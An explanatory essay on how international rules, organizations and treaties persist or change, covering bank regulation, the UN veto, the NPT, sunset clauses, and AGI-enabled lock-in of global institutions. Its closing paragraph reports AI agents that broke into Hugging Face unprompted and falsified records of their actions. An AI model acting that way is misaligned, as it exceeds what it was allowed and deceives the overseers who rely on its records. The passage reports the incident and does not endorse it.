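In this game, 144 students in Montpellier tried to make a remedy for an imaginary virus. They played in 24 groups of six and had 72 attempts each. They began with six ingredients and combined three at a time. Good combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths, and the best remedies needed a third-level ingredient from each path. In half the groups, all six players saw one another's results after every attempt. Each of the other groups was split into three pairs that worked separately for the first 36 attempts. After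 that, players took turns visiting another pair.

| Result by the end | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Found the third ingredient on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Found the third ingredient on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Found both | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups were ahead early on, but on average they had stopped improving by the 35th attempt. Players copied whoever was doing best, so whole groups followed one path and the early steps of the other no longer looked worth trying. Seven of the twelve partly connected groups found both ingredients, and all seven combined them. Working separately helps only if people try different things, and in three of the five groups that failed, all three pairs had happened to take the same path. This would happen in a quarter of groups, or three out of twelve, if each pair were equally likely to take either path.

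The game was designed to reward combining the two paths, and players could not forget what they had learned. Derex and Boyd point out that small isolated groups in the real world can lose skills, so reducing contact too much would do harm. *Divide and conquer* (2018), a follow-up by Derex, Charles Perreault and Boyd, supports this. Groups in that study accumulated the most when they were neither fully united nor too fragmented.

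Newer studies have not settled the matter. Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which data scientists looked for better solutions to difficult statistical problems. The groups in which information spread slowly produced better solutions every time, both on average and at their best. Participants adopted a solution only if it was better than their own, and this kind of copying makes a group converge on its early leader. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected groups do better when members follow the most common solution, and less connected groups do better when members copy the best performer.

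People can also work on a problem together instead of copying finished answers. In the *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) model, sparse networks perform better when people mostly copy, and dense networks perform better when they mostly collaborate. A dense network can get both benefits if its members collaborate first and copy later. Zollman (2025) reviewed the whole field and found no simple relation between the shape of a network and what its members come to believe. The evidence therefore supports a narrower worry about countries that copy the current leader on a problem where progress takes many steps, but not the general claim that countries would learn more if they talked less.

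What governments share, and when, may matter more than how much they share. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) found in an experiment with 16-person networks that tightly clustered groups gathered more varied facts but produced less varied theories. A 2018 study by the same researchers, listed on Northeastern University's *Collective Cognition* page, found that contact raised the average quality of people's answers but lowered the quality of the best one, and that regular breaks from contact improved the group's results. An international health body might apply these findings by publishing outbreak data every day but comparing national policies only every few years. But the experiments used short laboratory tasks, and a government that has staked its reputation on a policy may not drop it after such a comparison.

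### When safer banks make a more dangerous system

A rule can fail even after countries have tested it thoroughly, and a failure that strikes every country at once is often worse than the same number of failures spread out. Beale, Rand, Battey and colleagues modelled this with banks in *Individual versus systemic risk and the regulator's dilemma* (2011). Each bank divides its money among several assets that suffer random losses, and it fails if its total losses exceed its reserves. A bank that spreads its money across more assets lowers its own risk. But if every bank spreads its money in the same way, they all hold the same portfolio and fail together.

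An invented example with two banks and two assets shows the size of the effect. Each year, each asset independently loses between 0 and 10 per cent of its value, with every amount equally likely. A bank fails if it loses more than 9 per cent. If the banks hold different assets, each has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.

If both banks instead put half their money in each asset, they fail only when the two losses add up to more than 18 per cent, which requires both losses to exceed 8 per cent. Both do so 4 per cent of the time, and in half of those cases the total is above 18. Each bank's risk of failure falls from 10 per cent to 2, but because the banks now always fail together, the risk of a double failure rises from 1 per cent to 2.

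| Who holds what | A given bank fails | Exactly one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank holds a different asset | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| One holds 75/25, the other 25/75 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Both hold 50/50 | 2% | 0% | 2% |

The best arrangement depends on how much worse a double failure is than a single one. Identical portfolios do the least harm on average if a double failure is less than four times as bad. Above that, the banks should hold different mixtures, and if it is more than 46 times as bad, they should not overlap at all. Beale and colleagues reached the same general conclusion, that banks should differ more from one another when the harm grows faster with the number of failing banks. A regulator who inspected each bank separately would miss this, because each bank looks safest with the 50/50 mixture.

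The model treats losses as random events that banks can't influence, and it leaves out loans between banks, through which one failure can cause others. It also doesn't explain why banks would all choose the same portfolio. The legal scholar Roberta Romano thinks international rules gave them a reason to.

### Did the Basel accords spread one mistake?

The Basel accords are agreements on how much capital (owners' money that absorbs losses) banks must have. A committee of central banks and bank supervisors negotiates them in Basel, Switzerland. They have no legal force of their own, but more than a hundred countries adopted the first accord, from 1988. It required $8 of capital for a $100 loan to a company and only $4 for a $100 home mortgage. In 2001, American regulators lowered the requirement to $1.60 per $100 for the highest-rated securities made from bundles of loans, including mortgages.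 The second accord, published in 2004, set the same requirement internationally for banks using its standard method.

Under internationally agreed rules, a bank with $8 of capital could make $100 of company loans or own $500 of top-rated mortgage securities. In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014), Romano argues that these rules encouraged banks in many countries to follow similar strategies. The regulators had misjudged the risk of mortgages, and because they had agreed on common rules, their mistake contributed to a global crisis in 2008. Romano doubts that regulators can ever predict which rules will be best in a fast-changing market, and concludes that they should leave more room for countries to differ.

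One reply is that other causes mattered more. American house prices had risen far beyond what buyers could afford, and many of the worst mortgages came from lenders that the accords didn't cover. Financial firms relied heavily on short-term loans, which lenders stopped making when they became afraid. AIG, one of the largest firms the American government rescued, was an insurance company. The United States had also not yet put the second accord into general use.

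Canada's banks also followed the Basel accords, but none of them failed in the crisis, so a shared rule can't have been enough to cause disaster by itself. However, Canada required more capital than the common minimum and limited a bank's total assets to about 20 times its capital, no matter how safe the assets seemed. American commercial banks also had a limit on total borrowing, so Canada's limit can't fully explain why its banks did better. The third Basel accord, agreed in 2010, added a similar limit for everyone. Romano's claim is a plausible explanation of why so many banks owned the same assets, but it doesn't explain the whole crisis well.

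A second reply is that countries with different rules might race to the bottom, each loosening its rules to attract business. A country that does so gains jobs and taxes, while foreigners bear part of the loss if its banks collapse. American banks complained in the 1980s that Japanese competitors could lend more cheaply because they held less capital, and this complaint was one reason for the first accord. Such a race would also end the variety, since every country would eventually copy the loosest rules.

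Romano's proposal tries to meet this objection. It would let a country depart from the Basel rules after other countries had reviewed its plan. Those countries would monitor the results and could withdraw permission if the departure made the world's financial system more dangerous. This would prevent the most obvious undercutting. But the reviewers might share the assumptions behind the common rule, just as most regulators shared the belief before 2008 that mortgages were safe. If so, they would reject the experiments that could prove them wrong.

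### When one failure is enough

A banking crisis does enormous damage, but countries survive it and can change their rules afterwards. Some catastrophes would also leave countries that chance, but others would not. Suppose ten countries each need a safety rule, and any rule has a 5 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw. They can all adopt the same rule, or each can adopt a different one with an independent chance of being flawed.

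| | One common rule | Ten different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of countries whose rule fails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one country's rule fails | 5% | 40% |
| Every country's rule fails | 5% | About 1 in 10 trillion |

Variety doesn't change the average number of failures, but it makes it almost impossible for every country to fail at once and much more likely that at least one will. If the rules concern which wheat to plant, variety is much safer, because one fungus could destroy the harvest everywhere if all ten countries grew the same kind. With ten kinds, the countries that escaped could feed the others. But if the rules concern how to contain a pathogen that could kill people everywhere, a single failure is enough to cause disaster (a weakest-link problem), and ten different rules would raise the risk from 5 per cent to 40 per cent.

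When nobody knows the best answer, countries that try different approaches can also learn from one another's mistakes, as early modern states did, if they survive them. But learning takes time, as it does in Zollman's slow networks, and a danger may arrive before countries have finished comparing results.

In practice, the two options differ less than they do in the table, because ten national rules could share a flaw, just as ten laboratories could if they all relied on one safety study. A common rule can also be better than the average national one if states pool their knowledge to write it. Both points favour a common rule for the worst pathogens and mean that variety between countries protects less than the calculation implies.

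States can also write a common rule that doesn't depend on a single safeguard. They could require every laboratory to use two safeguards that work in different ways, such as sealed rooms and strains that can't survive outside the laboratory. If each safeguard has a 5 per cent chance of a hidden flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent.

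Choosing those safeguards is hardest when nobody knows which ones work and an escape could be disastrous. Laboratories could first compare containment methods using harmless bacteria with a genetic marker, so that they could learn from an escape without making anyone ill. Staff might take less care with harmless bacteria, and a dangerous pathogen might spread in other ways, so good results would not prove that a method was safe. But a method that let the harmless bacteria escape would be a poor one to require in every country.

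## Do international agreements and institutions outlive their purpose?

If states required every laboratory to use the same containment method and it later proved poor, they would have to change the rule. Many scholars of international relations have assumed that such changes are hard. A good many international organizations have disappeared, although these scholars have also assumed that they almost never do. But organizations with members all over the world have tended to last, and a body guarding against worldwide disasters would need such a membership.

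### How often do international organizations die?

In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) recorded the status in 2015 of 561 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2005. She included only those with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets, and excluded any set up by other international organizations. She counted an organization as dead if its members had dissolved it, if it had merged with another or been replaced by a substantially different successor, or if it had shown no activity for ten years.

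By this definition, 218 of the 561 had died, or 39 per cent. Their average age at death was 23, and about half of the deaths came within twenty years of founding. That average understates how long organizations last, because it leaves out those still operating. Of the 24 that states founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015. The risk of death was highest in the first three decades and levelled off at around fifty years.

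| How the organization ended | Number |
|---|---|
| A successor replaced it | 61 |
| Its members dissolved it | 58 |
| It faded away through inactivity | 48 |
| It merged with another or was absorbed | 40 |
| Its founding treaty expired | 4 |

The table helps explain why much of the system persists even though organizations often die. In the 101 cases of succession or merger, states usually continued at least some of the work elsewhere. For instance, the League of Nations counts as dead, but the United Nations took over several of its functions. Only about a fifth of all 561 organizations ended without a formal successor.

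Organizations with worldwide membership lasted longer. Over the two centuries, 28 per cent of them died, compared with 41 per cent of regional ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that a body with many different members can stay useful to some of them when others lose interest. But the number of members may partly be a result of success, since states join organizations that work well and leave those that don't.

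An organization's survival also depends on its subject. Of the 47 organizations that existed when the First World War began, 16 had disappeared by 1929, including both security organizations but only 2 of the 19 technical ones. The survivors included the Universal Postal Union and the forerunner of today's International Telecommunication Union, which did useful work that threatened nobody. An agency that collected disease reports might be as durable. One that inspected weapons might not survive a war between its most powerful members, even though the world would need it most then.

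Large and important organizations are also harder to end than small ones. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found only twenty-one cases of a major organization dying since 1815.

### Organizations that survive without doing their job

An organization can count as alive under Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's definition and still achieve almost nothing. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) looked for such cases among seventy economic organizations that aimed at free trade between their members. She classified each organization year by year from 1948 to 2013, based on its meetings and its members' trade.

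She judged the trade with a gravity model, a standard formula that predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and links such as a shared language. She called an organization alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much as the model predicted. If it was active but its members traded less than predicted, she called it a "zombie". She counted it as dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, a standard reference work, omitted it or listed it as inactive. On this measure, about 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

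The 10 per cent is consistent with Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 39 per cent. She counts an organization that operated for twenty years before a successor replaced it as one death, but most of its years can count as living or zombie in Gray's data. Gray wrote in a 2026 policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, that international organizations "very rarely die outright", which is true only if replacement doesn't count as dying.

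The label "zombie" is also harsh for some of these organizations. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade but built what many observers regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Gray acknowledged that her basic measure would not capture such a change of purpose, and she checked for it separately. Trade also depends on many things outside a secretariat's control, so a low trade figure is weak evidence that the organization itself failed.

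Dormancy can be useful, because keeping an office open is cheap and a new treaty takes a long time to negotiate. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation began in 1948 to coordinate the Marshall Plan, US aid to help rebuild Europe. When the money ran out, its members kept meeting but produced little. In 1961 they turned it into the OECD, which collects data and reviews economic policy for its members. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, went eighteen years without a full meeting until 2012.

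Gray found that organizations were more likely to be alive when their staff had real autonomy and their headquarters were in a city where people wanted to work. She measured each city's appeal by the extra pay the US State Department gives its employees for living there. Capable, independent officials therefore seem to keep an organization working, but they may also develop aims that its member states never gave them.

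### Officials with aims of their own

Barnett and Finnemore argued in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) that international officials have power of their own, even without armies or much money. Governments rely on them to define problems, for example by deciding who counts as a refugee or what a poor country needs in order to develop. Officials need general rules and specialized knowledge to do this work, and both can lead them away from the organization's purpose.

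| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| A procedure becomes the goal | UN officials held elections in war-torn countries even when there were signs that voting was premature |
| Officials apply one remedy everywhere | In the Asian financial crisis, the International Monetary Fund prescribed much the same budget cuts and high interest rates as it had in Latin America |
| Exceptions become routine | The UN refugee agency gradually relaxed its conditions for sending refugees home, and more of them returned against their will |
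| Officials stop hearing outside criticism | The World Bank described Lesotho in a way that matched the projects it knew how to run, but not what other experts saw there |
| Departments pursue conflicting aims | In Bosnia, the UN tried to stay neutral while also protecting civilians under attack |

Barnett and Finnemore chose these examples to illustrate their theory, so they can't show how common such failures are. Outside causes may also explain some of the failures. Governments pressured the refugee agency, for instance, and gave the UN mission in Bosnia conflicting instructions. The theory is most persuasive for organizations with vague goals and no clear measure of success. An agency trying to prevent rare disasters would be one of these, because a decade without a pandemic might be due to good work or to luck.

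They also claimed that international organizations can fail repeatedly without being punished, let alone dismantled. The 218 deaths show that states do dismantle organizations, but not that they choose the bad ones. Twenty-nine per cent of existing organizations died in the 1940s and only 5 per cent in the 1980s, and their performance is unlikely to have differed that much between the two decades. War seems to have been a more important cause than poor performance. In peacetime, states have replaced some technical bodies that needed restructuring, which is better evidence that they correct failures.

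These figures don't measure whether the members of a surviving organization can change its rules. Four agreements show how much this depends on who must consent to a change.

### The veto that protects itself

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto its decisions. Many smaller states disliked this at the 1945 San Francisco conference, where governments agreed on the UN Charter. According to the economist Augusto Lopez-Claros in the Fiker Institute's *Reforming the UN Charter* (2026), seventeen states accepted the veto only after Article 109 promised a review conference within ten years, which they understood as an implicit promise to abolish it. Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* quotes the American delegate John Foster Dulles acknowledging that governments would not have accepted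 the Charter without the chance of a review.

The conference has never taken place. In 1955 the General Assembly agreed to hold it at an appropriate time but set no date. Two thirds of the Assembly, or 129 of today's 193 members, could convene it with the support of any nine of the Council's fifteen members. No permanent member could veto that decision. But the conference could only recommend changes, and these would take effect only after two thirds of UN members had ratified them, including all five permanent members, so each of the five can block any attempt to remove its veto.

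States have amended the Charter only to enlarge the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council and to adjust Article 109 to match. The latest amendment dates from 1973, and the list of permanent members still includes the Soviet Union. States have found it easier to change how the Charter works in practice. Since 2022 the Assembly has met within ten days of any veto to hold the country that cast it to account. The meeting may embarrass that country but can't overturn the veto.

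The Global Challenges Foundation's *Article 109 Coalition launches at UNGA* (2025) reports that a coalition named after Article 109 has launched a campaign for the conference. The Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* sets out a timetable in which the Assembly would approve the conference in 2027. Bellion-Jourdan's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* (2026) argues that better-designed negotiations could overcome the present deadlock. They might well produce a conference, but they could not remove the need for all five ratifications. Some supporters of reform also fear that a conference held while the great powers are so divided would produce a weaker Charter. The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *Reviving the UN Charter After 80 Years* takes this concern seriously but replies that people have been saying since 1955 that it is the wrong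 time.

The permanent members gain most from the present rules, which clearly harm others. In 2022, for example, Russia was able to veto a resolution condemning its own invasion of Ukraine. But the veto also keeps the Council from ordering military action against a nuclear power, which might start the kind of war the UN exists to prevent. It is also a safeguard for anyone who fears a world authority that nobody can resist. These are reasons to give some powerful states a veto, but they aren't reasons to keep the same list of states as in 1945.

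### A treaty made permanent after 25 years

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, divides its members into two legal classes. Those that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons, and all others promise not to acquire any. In return, the nuclear states promise to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The five states allowed to keep their weapons are also the five permanent members of the Security Council.

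The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. Italy, West Germany and others were unwilling to give up nuclear weapons forever without knowing how the bargain would turn out. The negotiators therefore agreed that after 25 years a conference would decide, by majority, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, with no option to let it end.

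In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without a vote. Some states, including Indonesia, would have preferred fixed periods so that they could keep pressing the nuclear states to disarm. They instead received promises, including stronger reviews every five years and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Several later review conferences ended without an agreed statement, and the Middle East still has no such zone. Amending the treaty requires the consent of a majority of members, including every nuclear state in it, so these states can block changes to their legal position, much as they can block changes to their vetoes in the UN Security Council.

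The extension therefore took away the other members' best opportunity to bargain. But it probably also preserved a useful restraint. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today. The treaty isn't the only reason, since military alliances, high costs and pressure from the superpowers also kept countries from building them. But it gives inspectors legal access to nuclear sites and gives each member some assurance that its neighbours aren't building weapons.

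If the members had renewed the treaty for another 25 years in 1995, they would have had to decide again in 2020, during a pandemic and soon after the United States had left both the nuclear agreement with Iran and its missile treaty with Russia. A government considering nuclear weapons could have used the deadline to demand concessions or prepare for the treaty's end.

### Coca and the drug convention

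The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 requires its members to limit drugs such as heroin, cocaine and cannabis to medical and scientific uses. It also lists the coca leaf, which people in the Andes have chewed for thousands of years, and it gave countries 25 years from its entry into force to end the practice. Bolivia joined in 1976. More than thirty years later, under President Evo Morales, who had led a coca growers' union, it tried to have the ban on chewing removed.

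An amendment to the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs can take effect without a conference if no member objects within eighteen months. Bolivia proposed one in 2009 to lift the ban on coca chewing, and eighteen countries objected, including the United States. Most of them had no tradition of coca chewing, so the ban did not harm them, and they feared that one exception would encourage others. Governments with strict drug laws also benefit from the convention as a whole, because it makes legalizing the same drugs harder for their neighbours.

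Bolivia then withdrew, with effect from the start of 2012, and applied to rejoin with a reservation allowing traditional uses of the leaf. Opposition from a single member could block the exception while Bolivia remained in the convention, but a reservation made on rejoining is allowed unless a third of the members object. Blocking it would have taken about sixty objections. Only fifteen countries objected, and Bolivia rejoined in 2013.

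The ban on chewing lasted because it was difficult to change, rather than because it still served a purpose. The rest of the convention is harder to judge. It helps keep morphine and other medicines out of the illegal market, but it also discourages countries from testing legal markets for milder drugs. Canada stayed in the convention when it legalized recreational cannabis in 2018, although this conflicted with its obligations. Governments can learn from Canada's experience, but a treaty loses some force each time a member openly ignores it.

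### The interim terms of Intelsat

Intelsat was the international organization that built and ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the source for the early history given here, proposes Intelsat as a model for an international project to build advanced AI. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. The United States was far ahead in satellite technology and wanted a quick success in its rivalry with the Soviet Union. It offered its partners interim terms that heavily favoured the United States, and in exchange it promised to negotiate permanent terms later.

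Votes depended on expected use of the satellite system, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent at first and guaranteed it at least 50.5 per cent. COMSAT, an American company, managed the system. The allies still had some influence, because fourteen kinds of important decision required votes from other members worth at least 12.5 per cent. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members could not agree within sixty days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5 per cent, so the European members could delay these decisions but not block them.

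The interim agreements required a report on the alternatives and required the United States to convene the negotiations, which began in 1969. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise the next year, and the permanent terms took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share of the vote at 40 per cent however much the country used the system, took management away from COMSAT after a transition that lasted until 1979, and made it easier for countries to set up regional systems.

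The United States gained most from the interim terms, which would have continued if the talks had failed. It still accepted less favourable ones, partly because it needed its partners. Foreign governments had to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and a system that the United States imposed would have been poor propaganda. The new terms also protected members' existing investments, and losing control of a telephone network is far less frightening than losing a veto over war. By contrast, the Charter's promised review had no fixed process, and no great power needed the result.

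The interim terms let Intelsat launch a satellite within a year and cover every inhabited continent by 1969, years earlier than if its members had first settled every dispute. But its near-monopoly held back regional systems for about a decade. After regional satellites and fibre-optic cables began to compete with it and the Cold War ended, the richer members lost interest and privatized it in 2001. States can therefore give up an organization when its main purpose has passed, at least when private companies can take over the service.

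### Making agreements expire

A sunset clause ends an arrangement on a set date unless its members renew it. For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied how often states use such provisions in a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection. The sample covers economics, the environment, human rights and security, and many of the agreements have only two parties. Limited durations were common. She argues that states choose them when they are unsure who will gain most from an agreement later on, as Italy and West Germany were with an agreement on nuclear weapons.

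Only four of the 218 defunct organizations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data ended because a treaty expired, since most treaties have no organization attached and states usually create organizations without an end date. States can also renew an agreement that is due to lapse, so a sunset clause may lead only to routine renewals, as it often has with national emergency powers.

The clause works well if members are much more likely to renew a useful agreement than a harmful one. Suppose each time an agreement comes up, they have a 95 per cent chance of renewing it if it is useful and a 50 per cent chance if it is harmful. The time between decisions then makes a large difference over a century.

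| Length of each term | Renewals needed in a century | Useful agreement survives | Harmful agreement survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 25 years | 4 | 81% | 6% |
| 50 years | 2 | 90% | 25% |

Ten-year terms remove nearly every harmful agreement, but they lose 40 per cent of the useful ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad it would be to keep a harmful agreement and how bad it would be to lose a useful one. If a lapse could lead to nuclear war, even the 19 per cent chance of losing a useful agreement under 25-year terms would be alarming. The figures assume that a harmful agreement stays equally easy to end, but those who profit from it may get better at defending it over time.

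An arms agreement is most likely to lapse when its members distrust one another, which is also when it can be most useful. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It had a ten-year term and could be extended once, by up to five years. The two governments extended it in February 2021, two days before it would have ended. It expired in February 2026, after Russia's war in Ukraine had made a replacement much harder to negotiate.

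States can avoid an abrupt expiry by scheduling a review instead of an end date. The agreement then continues unless members decide to change it, which favors those who prefer the existing terms. A sunset clause instead favors whoever is most content to see the agreement end. The better choice depends on whether a bad agreement or no agreement would be more dangerous.

### Leaving an agreement or changing it

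Most of the agreements in Koremenos's sample let members withdraw. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas examined withdrawals from 1815 to 2014 and found that a single exit often made no difference to how long an organization lasted, while several exits raised the risk that it would end. When a region's dominant country left, the shock could lead the remaining members to reform and strengthen the organization.

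These results show whether an organization survived, but not whether it still protected anyone. In 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which members can do with only three months' notice, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The treaty survived, but it failed in the case that mattered most to South Korea and Japan. In a weakest-link problem, such as a pathogen that could spread from any country, one member's exit might undo everything the others had done.

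An agreement that is easy to leave restrains its members less, even before anyone leaves. A government that can withdraw within weeks can threaten to do so whenever a rule becomes inconvenient, and its partners will hesitate to disarm or close a laboratory. But countries may refuse to join an agreement they can never leave. One compromise is a long notice period, such as two years, with inspections continuing until the withdrawal takes effect, which would give the other members time to respond.

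Members can have less need to leave a treaty when it is easier to change. Members of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals can change it in two ways. To add a new chemical, they must adopt an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. To speed up cuts in a chemical already listed, they can make an "adjustment", which binds every member after six months without ratification.

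Members try to agree on adjustments by consensus. If that fails, they can adopt one by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Neither group can impose a change on the other, and no single country can veto one. Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, so members have current evidence when they decide.

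The original protocol required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1998. As evidence of the damage grew and industry found substitutes, members used the procedure to tighten this requirement. In 1990 they agreed to eliminate these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Members have made every adjustment by consensus, although the possibility of a vote may have discouraged countries from holding out.

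This success came under favourable conditions. Members agreed on the goal, the substitutes were affordable, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. The drug convention also lets a majority of a UN commission change how strictly it controls a drug, but countries still disagree about prohibition itself. In 2020 the commission voted by only 27 to 25 to remove cannabis from the category with the tightest controls, and the general ban on recreational use stayed in place.

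Binding adjustments could also gradually give an authority powers its members never meant it to have. The Montreal Protocol limits this risk by allowing adjustments only for chemicals that members have already agreed to control. States could apply the same limit to a ban on releasing dangerous organisms. The ban could be permanent, while a majority drawn from both richer and poorer countries could replace a required containment method that had proved faulty. The old method would stay in force until members agreed on a new one, so a dispute would not leave laboratories without a rule. But if the old method was likely to cause an escape, members would also need a quick way to suspend the work.

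## Could advanced AI make a global arrangement permanent?

Every treaty and government so far has depended on people to carry out its rules. Those people grow old, change their minds and sometimes refuse orders, which is one reason bad arrangements eventually end. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work that people do. If AGI could inspect laboratories, direct the police and interpret the law, a global arrangement might continue long after people stopped wanting it.

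*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most detailed case that this could happen. It argues that an institution with AGI and unchallenged economic and military power could pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years. The paper focuses on what is feasible and says little about how likely anyone is to do it. The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), arguing that events in the lifetimes of people alive today are reasonably likely to shape the very long-term future.

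### Why institutions might stop decaying

Governments have usually fallen or changed course for one of a few reasons. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could weaken or remove each of them.

| Why governments have changed | Example | What might remove the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers intervened | The Allies ended Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" after 12 years | One institution dominates the world |
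| Leaders aged and died | Soviet and Chinese policy softened after Stalin and Mao | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
| New technology favoured new values | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Inventions run out, or the ruling power is too far ahead for them to matter |
| Insiders rebelled or stood aside | Soldiers let a coup go ahead | Loyal AI systems do the work of soldiers and police |

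To last, an institution would first have to preserve its purpose. A written constitution preserves its drafters' words but not their judgement, so later generations argue over how it applies to things the drafters never imagined. An AI that had studied the drafters' intentions at length could be stored and asked about new cases. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to work out what the US Constitution means.

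Copying errors need not build up over time, because computers can store several copies of data and use the version that most of them share. If each copy of an item has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage, the chance that most copies are damaged is about 0.03 per cent with three copies and about 0.001 per cent with five. Keeping copies on different continents would also let the data survive an earthquake or a local war.

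The AI systems acting on the stored goal would have to stay loyal while they learned about a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI for each difficult case, or brief several copies differently and have them compare their conclusions. It could also regularly reset the systems that do routine work to a tested state and have less experienced copies supervise them.

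These methods would keep out good arguments as well as corrupting influences. An institution that was very afraid of drift could ban work in philosophy, or stop technological progress altogether, so that its AI never encountered a question it had not already considered. Complete stagnation would be one of the worst kinds of permanence, but also the easiest to achieve. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society that accepted it could remain stable on Earth for millions of years.

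Enforcement could become cheap enough to reach everyone. In 2022, renting computing power probably comparable to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour. At that price, having a human-level AI watch one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the world's annual output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the annual cost would fall to $7 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade.

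They doubt that a dominant institution would need to watch people so closely. It might only have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or settling parts of space that it did not control. MacAskill thinks it might not need to watch them at all, because most minds in a world with AGI would probably be artificial. Their makers could choose what those minds wanted, so a dictator could rule a population designed to approve of him.

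This would come close to what Toby Ord calls a desired dystopia. It could also happen without a dictator. If people designed each new generation to share their own moral views, mistaken views that now tend to die out with the people who hold them would persist indefinitely.

### How a short hold on power could become a permanent one

A regime would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can count on only ten years in power. They use those years to make another twenty very likely, then use the twenty to secure forty. He calls the point at which this process sustains itself "lock-in escape velocity".

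Whether a regime becomes permanent depends on how quickly the threats to it shrink. Suppose a regime has a 10 per cent chance of losing power during its first ten years. The table compares three assumptions about how that risk changes afterwards.

| Assumption | Lasts about 1,000 years | Lasts about a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Every ten-year period brings the same 10% risk | 0.003% | Practically zero |
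| Each period is twice as long as the last, with a 10% risk in each | 48% | 17% |
| Each period is twice as long as the last, with half the risk | 81% | 81% |

If each period is twice as long as the last, seven periods cover more than a thousand years and seventeen cover more than a million, so the regime faces danger less often. If the risk also halves each period, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, the risks never add up to more than 20 per cent, however many periods there are. A regime has a real chance of lasting forever only if its risks shrink fast enough for their total to stay limited.

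Human institutions have not followed this pattern. International organizations become less likely to cease to exist as they get older, but the risk levels off at around fifty years, and premodern states seem to have become more vulnerable with age. The argument therefore depends on AI changing how institutions age, and no historical record can show whether it would.

A gradual process would still be easier to begin than a single decision to lock in the future. Leaders would not have to pay for permanent control in advance or agree on which values to preserve. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people who were reluctant to lock anything in might accept measures that kept society stable for a few decades. MacAskill adds that rapid technological change would give leaders good reasons for such measures. For example, widespread surveillance might help them stop a terrorist from making a pathogen,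 and would also help them stay in office.

For this reason, he thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to rule forever, and that reaching escape velocity may already be possible. Some of what people entrench might be good. In his example, the American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted over two centuries, and those values could last far longer if the United States built the first AGI and based its institutions on them. Finnveden and colleagues similarly think it might be good to make an institution that can change only through a few accepted processes, such as voting and moral reflection.

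### Would the AI stay loyal?

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing information and surviving disruption solid, but they are less sure that anyone could make AI systems loyal and keep them that way. Current systems give good reason for doubt. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI planned and carried out a break-in at Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models. No human had told them to do it, according to *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), a Greek version of Trager's *Foreign Affairs* essay on slowing the AI race. The agents knew that OpenAI would disapprove, and they found a way to falsify the records of what they had done.

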